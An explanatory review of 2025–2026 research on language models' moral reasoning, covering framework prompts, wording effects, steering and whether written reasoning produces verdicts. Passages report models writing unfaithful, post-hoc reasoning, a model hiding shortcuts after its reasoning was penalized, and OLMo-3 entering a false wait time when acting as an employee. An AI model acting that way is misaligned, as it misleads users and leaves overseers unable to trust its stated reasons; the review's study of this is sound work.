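The team suggests that models do best on the first two theories because these are common in academic writing, or because of how companies train models. That is plausible, but each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so the experts may have set harder tests for some theories than for others.

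The team also warns that users who assign a less familiar theory may get weaker reasoning, since scores varied widely between models. Under virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning scored 28, while that of Qwen3-235B, an open model, scored 71. Much of this gap may be an artifact, because companies often release only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, and summaries leave things out. The two models' answers scored 75 and 77, respectively.

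By design, the benchmark's scores can't show whether assigning a theory leads to better verdicts. As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1). This is good evidence that the grading doesn't favor one side, but it also means a model could reach its verdict first, defend it skillfully and get a high score.

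Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They had models write their own grading criteria, as the human experts had done. The criteria from three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. Even models with 3 to 8 billion parameters covered more than 80%. When Zhu and Lazar used AI models to rewrite the 44% of human criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own standards, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

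The rewriting may have made the test too easy. Afterward, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 89.0, close to the 90.2 of Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment with model-written criteria is more informative about frameworks. If even small models can list most of the considerations in a case when asked, a prompt that lists them may add little. A framework could still provide a way to weigh those considerations, which is what the theories disagree about.

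### How much rewording alone can do

A framework prompt changes the wording of a question as well as its ethical content, and wording alone can greatly change a model's verdicts. In early 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering was much more utilitarian about trolley problems than GPT-4o, which was not trained that way. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their test with four OpenAI models and added three new versions of the prompt. The original prompt names the trolley problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" The table shows how often each model approved of pulling the lever, based on 100 answers per cell.

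| Model | Original | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o seems to reject the utilitarian answer in the first column and accept it in the third, but this largely reflects a difference in its willingness to answer rather than in its moral theory. In most of its responses to the original prompt, it refused to answer or didn't take a side, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that makes the model cautious about giving advice.

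Answers to the footbridge case were less stable. Describing the case in full raised o3-mini's approval of pushing the man from 2% to 71%, while GPT-4o never approved. GPT-4o-mini approved in 92% of answers when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible, but in none when he described the case and asked "Should I?" A person can think an act is permissible without thinking they should do it, so GPT-4o-mini's answers may be consistent. But that distinction can't explain why GPT-4o's trolley answers changed when Himmelreich merely described the case.

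These results show why researchers need to compare a framework's effect with the effect of rephrasing the prompt. Suppose a researcher adds "apply utilitarianism" to a trolley prompt and GPT-4o then approves of pulling the lever 90% of the time. The framework would appear to have raised approval by 76 percentage points compared with the original prompt, but lowered it by 10 compared with the full description.

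A fair test would use perhaps ten wordings with the framework and ten without, and check whether the gap between the two averages is large relative to the variation within each set. Both sets of prompts should have the same structure. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which used everyday disputes posted on Reddit, found that superficial edits had little effect on whom models blamed. Changing the point of view had a larger effect, as did changing the prompt's structure, such as whether the verdict came before or after the explanation. Most of the verdicts that changed were in borderline cases, where people are also most likely to want a framework.

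Researchers should also run all versions of a prompt in the same period. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the original trolley prompt twice, nine days apart, and its approval rate fell from 30% to 14%, even though OpenAI reported the same model version both times.

By this standard, Chakraborty and colleagues were right to include a prompt that asked for reasons without a framework. But they tested only one wording, and a different wording could easily reverse a 0.3-point advantage.

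### Setting the weights inside the model

Besides prompting a model, researchers can change its ethical leanings by steering, which alters its internal state as it generates text. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) compared steering with prompts that assigned percentages to utilitarianism and deontology, using 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and three small, older models.

For steering, they first located parts of the network that were active in both kinds of reasoning and fed into separate parts for each. By partly blocking one route or the other, they found two directions in the model's internal state, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. As the model generates each piece of text, the method makes the smallest change to the state h that satisfies this equation, where k is a fixed scaling factor:

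k × (d − u) · h = ln(deontology weight ÷ utilitarianism weight)

With equal weights, the right side is 0 and the state leans neither way. With 80% of the weight on utilitarianism, the right side is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −1.39, so the state must lean toward u.

Each model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason naming the main framework behind it. The table shows the average probability of naming utilitarianism for two of the models.

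| Utilitarian weight requested | Llama 2: prompt | Llama 2: steering | Vicuna: prompt | Vicuna: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% | 100% | 94% |
| 60% | 76% | 62% | 99% | 57% |
| 50% | 37% | 51% | 89% | 52% |
| 40% | 10% | 41% | 75% | 42% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% | 23% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Prompts worked almost perfectly when they assigned a single framework. When they requested a weighted mix, the model tended to switch abruptly between frameworks rather than shift gradually with the weights. Steering followed the requested weights much more closely.

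The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the prompts, though, because the model had instructions to settle close cases in favor of the heavier framework and then had to name the *main* framework it had relied on. If utilitarianism has 80% of the weight, naming it every time is a reasonable way to follow those instructions.

A bigger limitation is that Yuan and colleagues measured which framework the model named, but not whether its verdicts changed. The required format also put the verdict before the reason, so the model could have reached the same verdict as before and named a different theory to justify it. When people checked 100 responses each from Llama 2 and Vicuna, the justification matched the named framework in 81% and 85% of them, respectively, so the models sometimes named a theory without applying it.

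It is also uncertain how far models separate the theories internally. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models and found partly distinct patterns for five ethical frameworks. But the classifiers also relied to some extent on superficial features of the test questions, so some of the differences between these patterns may reflect wording rather than moral theory.

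### Newer models and the people they advise

No published study appears to have measured how framework prompts affect the verdicts of the strongest models of late 2026. The 12 models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested are much weaker, and the effect could be larger or smaller in newer ones. Newer models may gain less from a list of considerations because they already produce a good one unprompted. But they may also follow instructions more faithfully, in which case an assigned theory would determine their verdicts more often.

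The choice of framework can also affect people who never see the prompt. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a version of GPT-4o set up to reason as either a deontologist or a utilitarian. The paper concludes that such models can change people's own moral leanings.

The researchers measured those leanings with 20 dilemmas and a method called process dissociation. In its standard form, harming someone serves the greater good in only half of the dilemmas. Suppose a participant rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it does not serve the greater good and in 60% of the cases where it does. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which reflects how much the consequences change her answer. Her deontological score is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86, which reflects how often she rejects harm when consequences don't determine her answer.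 Separate scores are useful because someone who becomes more willing to cause harm may care more about consequences or may just care less about harming people.

A shift in either score shows that the advice influenced people, but not that it improved their judgment. A nurse who asked the utilitarian version about the dying woman might become more willing to lie to patients, and the theories also disagree about whether that is an improvement. She would probably give the advice less weight if she knew that someone had chosen the theory in advance. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants which framework the model had been assigned and comparing how far each half's views moved toward that framework.

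## Whether a language model's moral reasoning produces its verdict

When a nurse asks a language model whether she may tell a dying woman that her son is coming, the model may write a page of reasoning before it gives a verdict. That reasoning may not have led to the verdict, though the nurse will naturally assume it did. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful even when every sentence in it is sensible and the verdict is right.

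A model generates text in small pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it, so reasoning that comes before a verdict can influence it. But one answer may already be more likely than the others when the model starts writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

### How researchers test faithfulness

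There are four main tests:

- Switch reasoning off and see whether the verdict changes.
- Edit or cut the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and see whether the verdict changes with it.
- Add an influence that shouldn't matter and see whether the model mentions it. The nurse might write, "I'm sure a lie would be fine." If that turns a no into a yes, and the reasoning discusses only the woman's comfort, it has left out a cause of the verdict.
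- Examine the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning, and see whether a simple classifier can already predict the answer.

Each test can mislead. A model might give the same verdict with reasoning turned off because it can reach that verdict with or without written reasoning, much as people can do a sum on paper or in their heads. If the verdict changes, the cause may be the extra text rather than the arguments in it.

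Results outside ethics give reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning produces its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites earlier work in which even models trained to reason, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A classifier could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push it toward the other decision, its behavior changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. This result may not carry over to ethics, because choosing a tool is a much simpler decision than judging a dilemma. Training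 can also make written reasoning less informative. Google reported in October 2026 that after it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, the model discussed fewer shortcuts but took more without mentioning them.

### Five models with reasoning on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning off and three times with it on. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and then chose the ethical framework behind it from six options. The table shows how often each model's most common answer changed when reasoning was on. Tokens are the pieces of text a model generates, usually a little shorter than a word.

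| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed the named framework more often than the verdict in every model, as we would expect if models reach a verdict first and then choose a framework to fit it. But the framework also had more ways to change, because it had six options and the verdict was only yes or no. When Madur asked each question three times under the same setting, the verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, and the frameworks differed on 4 to 22. Much of the change in the table could therefore be variation between repeated runs.

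Another problem is that the models wrote very different amounts of reasoning. Claude wrote 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote about 80 times as much, so the low figure for Claude shows little about what longer reasoning would do. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a minimal amount of reasoning.

The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when reasoning was off. Five models make ten pairs, and on these scenarios an average of 5.4 pairs agreed without reasoning, compared with 6.7 with it (p = .026). Madur warns that this result would not remain significant after correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Because the 21 scenarios were selected for disagreement with reasoning off, agreement would also probably have risen somewhat if the models had answered again with reasoning still off. Agreement fell on the other 79 scenarios, which were unanimous without reasoning,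 because one model dissented on four of them once reasoning was on. A fairer test would use one batch of answers to pick the disputed scenarios and a new batch to compare agreement with and without reasoning.

Reasoning also seemed to make some models less sensitive to details such as a person's race or nationality. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets of matched cases without reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two inconsistent sets to one. This is the right kind of improvement to look for, but it amounts to a combined drop of four sets across the three models.

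### Reasons before or after the verdict

Another way to test whether reasoning matters is to change when the model writes it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used 640 dilemmas in which a model had to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Models wrote their reasoning either before or after choosing. Another model sorted the reasons by whether they concerned consequences, such as saving more lives, or duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

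When the groups differed in size, models favored the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned before choosing and 64% if they chose first. So the reasoning, or at least the act of writing it, changed their decisions. Reasoning first also made models cite consequences less often, in about 53% of their reasons, compared with about 62% when the reasons came after the choice.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose before reasoning rely on associations from their training data, such as the higher status of a doctor than a criminal, and then construct a justification based on consequences. This would resemble what some philosophers seemed to do when they fitted their view of the doctrine of double effect to their trolley verdicts. But the models also made different choices depending on whether they reasoned first, and this could explain why their reasons differed. A model that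 has saved one doctor instead of five criminals can hardly cite the number of lives saved, so it may mention the patients she will treat. Comparing only the cases in which a model made the same choice in both orders would show whether the order itself changes the reasons.

Models that mentioned the number of lives more often tended to save the larger group more often, and correlations like this between reasons and choices were generally stronger when the models reasoned before choosing. These correlations compare overall tendencies across models, so they can't show that a particular reason produced a particular choice.

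*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested models on disputes from Reddit. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed about 8%. Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three versions of the instructions in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. Of two related DeepSeek models, the one trained to reason did so in 61.3% of cases and the other in 58.6%.

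The same team examined 9,819 pieces of written reasoning and found that 58.3% took a side in the first third of the analysis, before properly considering both people's positions. Only 28.4% contained a serious attempt to check the conclusion. A language model classified the reasoning, and its labels for early commitment matched those of human raters in 87% of a sample of 99. But the model was given the final verdict, which could have led it to label an ambiguous early remark as a commitment.

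Taking a side early can be reasonable. If a man on Reddit admits to reading his sister's diary aloud at her wedding, a sensible judge will blame him almost immediately. Early commitment is a problem when the rest of the reasoning could not have changed the verdict, which readers can't determine from the text alone. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes a more direct measure. It tracks the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as it writes, and defines commitment as the point where the model's preference stabilizes.

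### Whether the arguments do the work

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studied dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. Models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

To find out whether the arguments explained this, Yuan and colleagues cut off each piece of reasoning just before it revealed the decision and had a second model predict the decision. The predictions were about 97% accurate for reasoning that ended in honesty and 53% accurate for reasoning that ended in deception. If both figures are the share of each kind that the second model identified correctly, it was right about 75% of the time overall and almost never predicted deception when the decision was honesty.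 The reasoning was therefore more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% figure as no better than chance. Still, about half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to be heading toward honesty, so someone reading the reasoning to catch a bad recommendation would often miss it.

The researchers think reasoning works partly by giving the model more chances to drift back to honesty, its stable default. Rewording the dilemma, generating the answer again or adding random noise to the model's internal state all changed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. That fits their explanation, but the models already leaned toward honesty about 80% of the time without reasoning. The rarer answer will usually change more often under such disturbances, so the asymmetry alone is weak evidence about the cause.

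*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a better control. In one scenario, a hospital employee must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs. A small model called OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest figure when asked what the employee should do, but when told that it was the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. About one time in five across the scenarios in the main analysis, the model took an action it had judged wrong.

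Some of that gap may come from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. More importantly, reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced violations more than an equally long task with no moral content, both in OLMo-3 and in a small Llama model that had the same problem. The extra text can't explain the whole effect, so the moral content seems to matter.

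But the content of the reasoning didn't always push models toward the better action. When following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and another model toward following it. So reasoning can cause a decision without improving it. These models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle such exceptions better.

### High-minded language

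Models can also produce impressive moral language that has little connection with their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested this with 13 models and six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug to save his wife. The researchers asked the models for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning, or for a response as a moral philosopher. Other models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stages 1 and 2 base their reasoning on punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 on social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 on abstract principles.

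The judges placed 86% of responses in the top two stages, whereas about half of human adults typically reason at stage 4. The type of prompt made no significant difference. Overall, the models' choices matched their stated reasons fairly well, but some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. They call this "moral decoupling" and suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without its substance.

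The high scores are believable but easy to explain, because companies train models to give answers that mention rights, dignity and harm, and much the same language places an answer in Kohlberg's top stages. The researchers acknowledge this circularity. The three judge models had similar training and may have rated the same phrases highly, so their agreement doesn't solve the problem. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human ones.

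The mismatch between reasons and choices would matter more, but Kohlberg's theory is a poor tool for detecting it. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons rather than their choices, and thought that someone at any stage might decide for or against stealing the drug. A model's appeal to universal respect for property is therefore consistent with a verdict that Heinz shouldn't steal. A stronger test would check whether the verdict follows from the stated principle. If a model outputs the principle that saving a life always outweighs property rights and then the verdict that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, the principle can't have produced the verdict.

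### Reasons that change with the case

*When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on 14,306 responses from three older models, including GPT-4o, to workplace dilemmas. Models were 12.0 percentage points more likely to endorse the proposed action when a dilemma emphasized scarce resources, and 11.3 points less likely when it emphasized severe outcomes. Utilitarian reasoning was also 6.7 points more common under scarcity, and duty-based reasoning was 2.4 points more common when outcomes were severe. The paper calls this "adaptive rationalization," meaning that models choose whichever framework justifies the conclusion that suits the context.

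That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Scarcity and severity are often good reasons to decide differently. A hospital with one ventilator should think harder than a hospital with fifty about who would benefit most. Uhlmann and colleagues had a much stronger case for rationalization, because they varied only cues to race. The shifts in reasoning were also modest, and a model that applied several principles consistently would mention different ones in different cases.

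A model can also switch frameworks within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, while another model scored how much each step relied on each of five ethical theories. Depending on the model, the leading theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions from one step to the next, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

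This is less chaotic than it sounds. If the leading theory at each step had been picked at random from the three most prominent ones, it would have changed 67% of the time and stayed the same throughout in about 4% of answers. A change could also be very slight, because the scorer divided 100 points among the five theories and the leading one often got only about 35. The instructions for the third step asked for "multiple perspectives," which invites a switch. Switching may even be useful, since models' accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when Huang and colleagues limited them to a single theory.

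They did find one sign that switching theories matters. When they challenged 40 of the answers with persuasive arguments, models changed position in 88% of attempts if the original reasoning had switched theories and in 68% if it had not. The sample was small, and difficult cases may cause models both to switch theories and to change position.

### Settled values or rationalization?

A defender of the models could argue that Claude's verdicts changed on only one scenario in 100 because its training had given it stable values, which its written reasoning merely describes. Similarly, thinking doesn't change most people's view of cruelty to animals, and when asked for reasons, they describe a settled value they already have. Many of Madur's scenarios were standard philosophical examples, so a model could also have learned the usual answers.

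Stable verdicts don't show whether a model's stated reasons produced them. The model could have a firm commitment to honesty and report it accurately, or it could have learned to say no whenever a question mentions lying and then write whatever reasons suit that answer. To tell these apart, researchers need to change the facts a stated reason depends on and check whether the verdict changes.

Suppose the model tells the nurse not to lie, because the woman might learn the truth from a relative and spend her last hour feeling betrayed. Researchers could first ask the model, in a separate conversation, which facts would make such a lie acceptable. They could then present new versions of the case:

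| Change to the case | If the model has settled values and reports them accurately | If it is rationalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can reach the woman before she dies | The verdict changes, or stays for a reason the model named in advance | The verdict stays, and a new reason replaces the old one |
| The nurse says she is sure a lie would be fine | The verdict stays | The verdict may change, and the reasoning doesn't mention her opinion |
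| Researchers insert "Yes, she may lie" at the start of the answer | The model corrects it | The model defends it |

Results could be mixed. A model might ignore the nurse's opinion but give a new reason for the same verdict each time researchers remove the old one. It would then have a stable rule that its reasoning doesn't describe. A hospital could still predict the model's verdicts, but a supervisor who reviewed its reasons wouldn't be checking the rule that produced them.

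Researchers would have to repeat each version many times, perhaps 50, because Madur's three answers per setting were too few to separate real changes from ordinary variation. They should also compare moral reasoning with an equally long task on another subject, as Reblitz-Richardson did, and give every model the same amount of reasoning. Ideally, they would use cases that philosophers have published less about, since a model is less likely to have memorized the answer.
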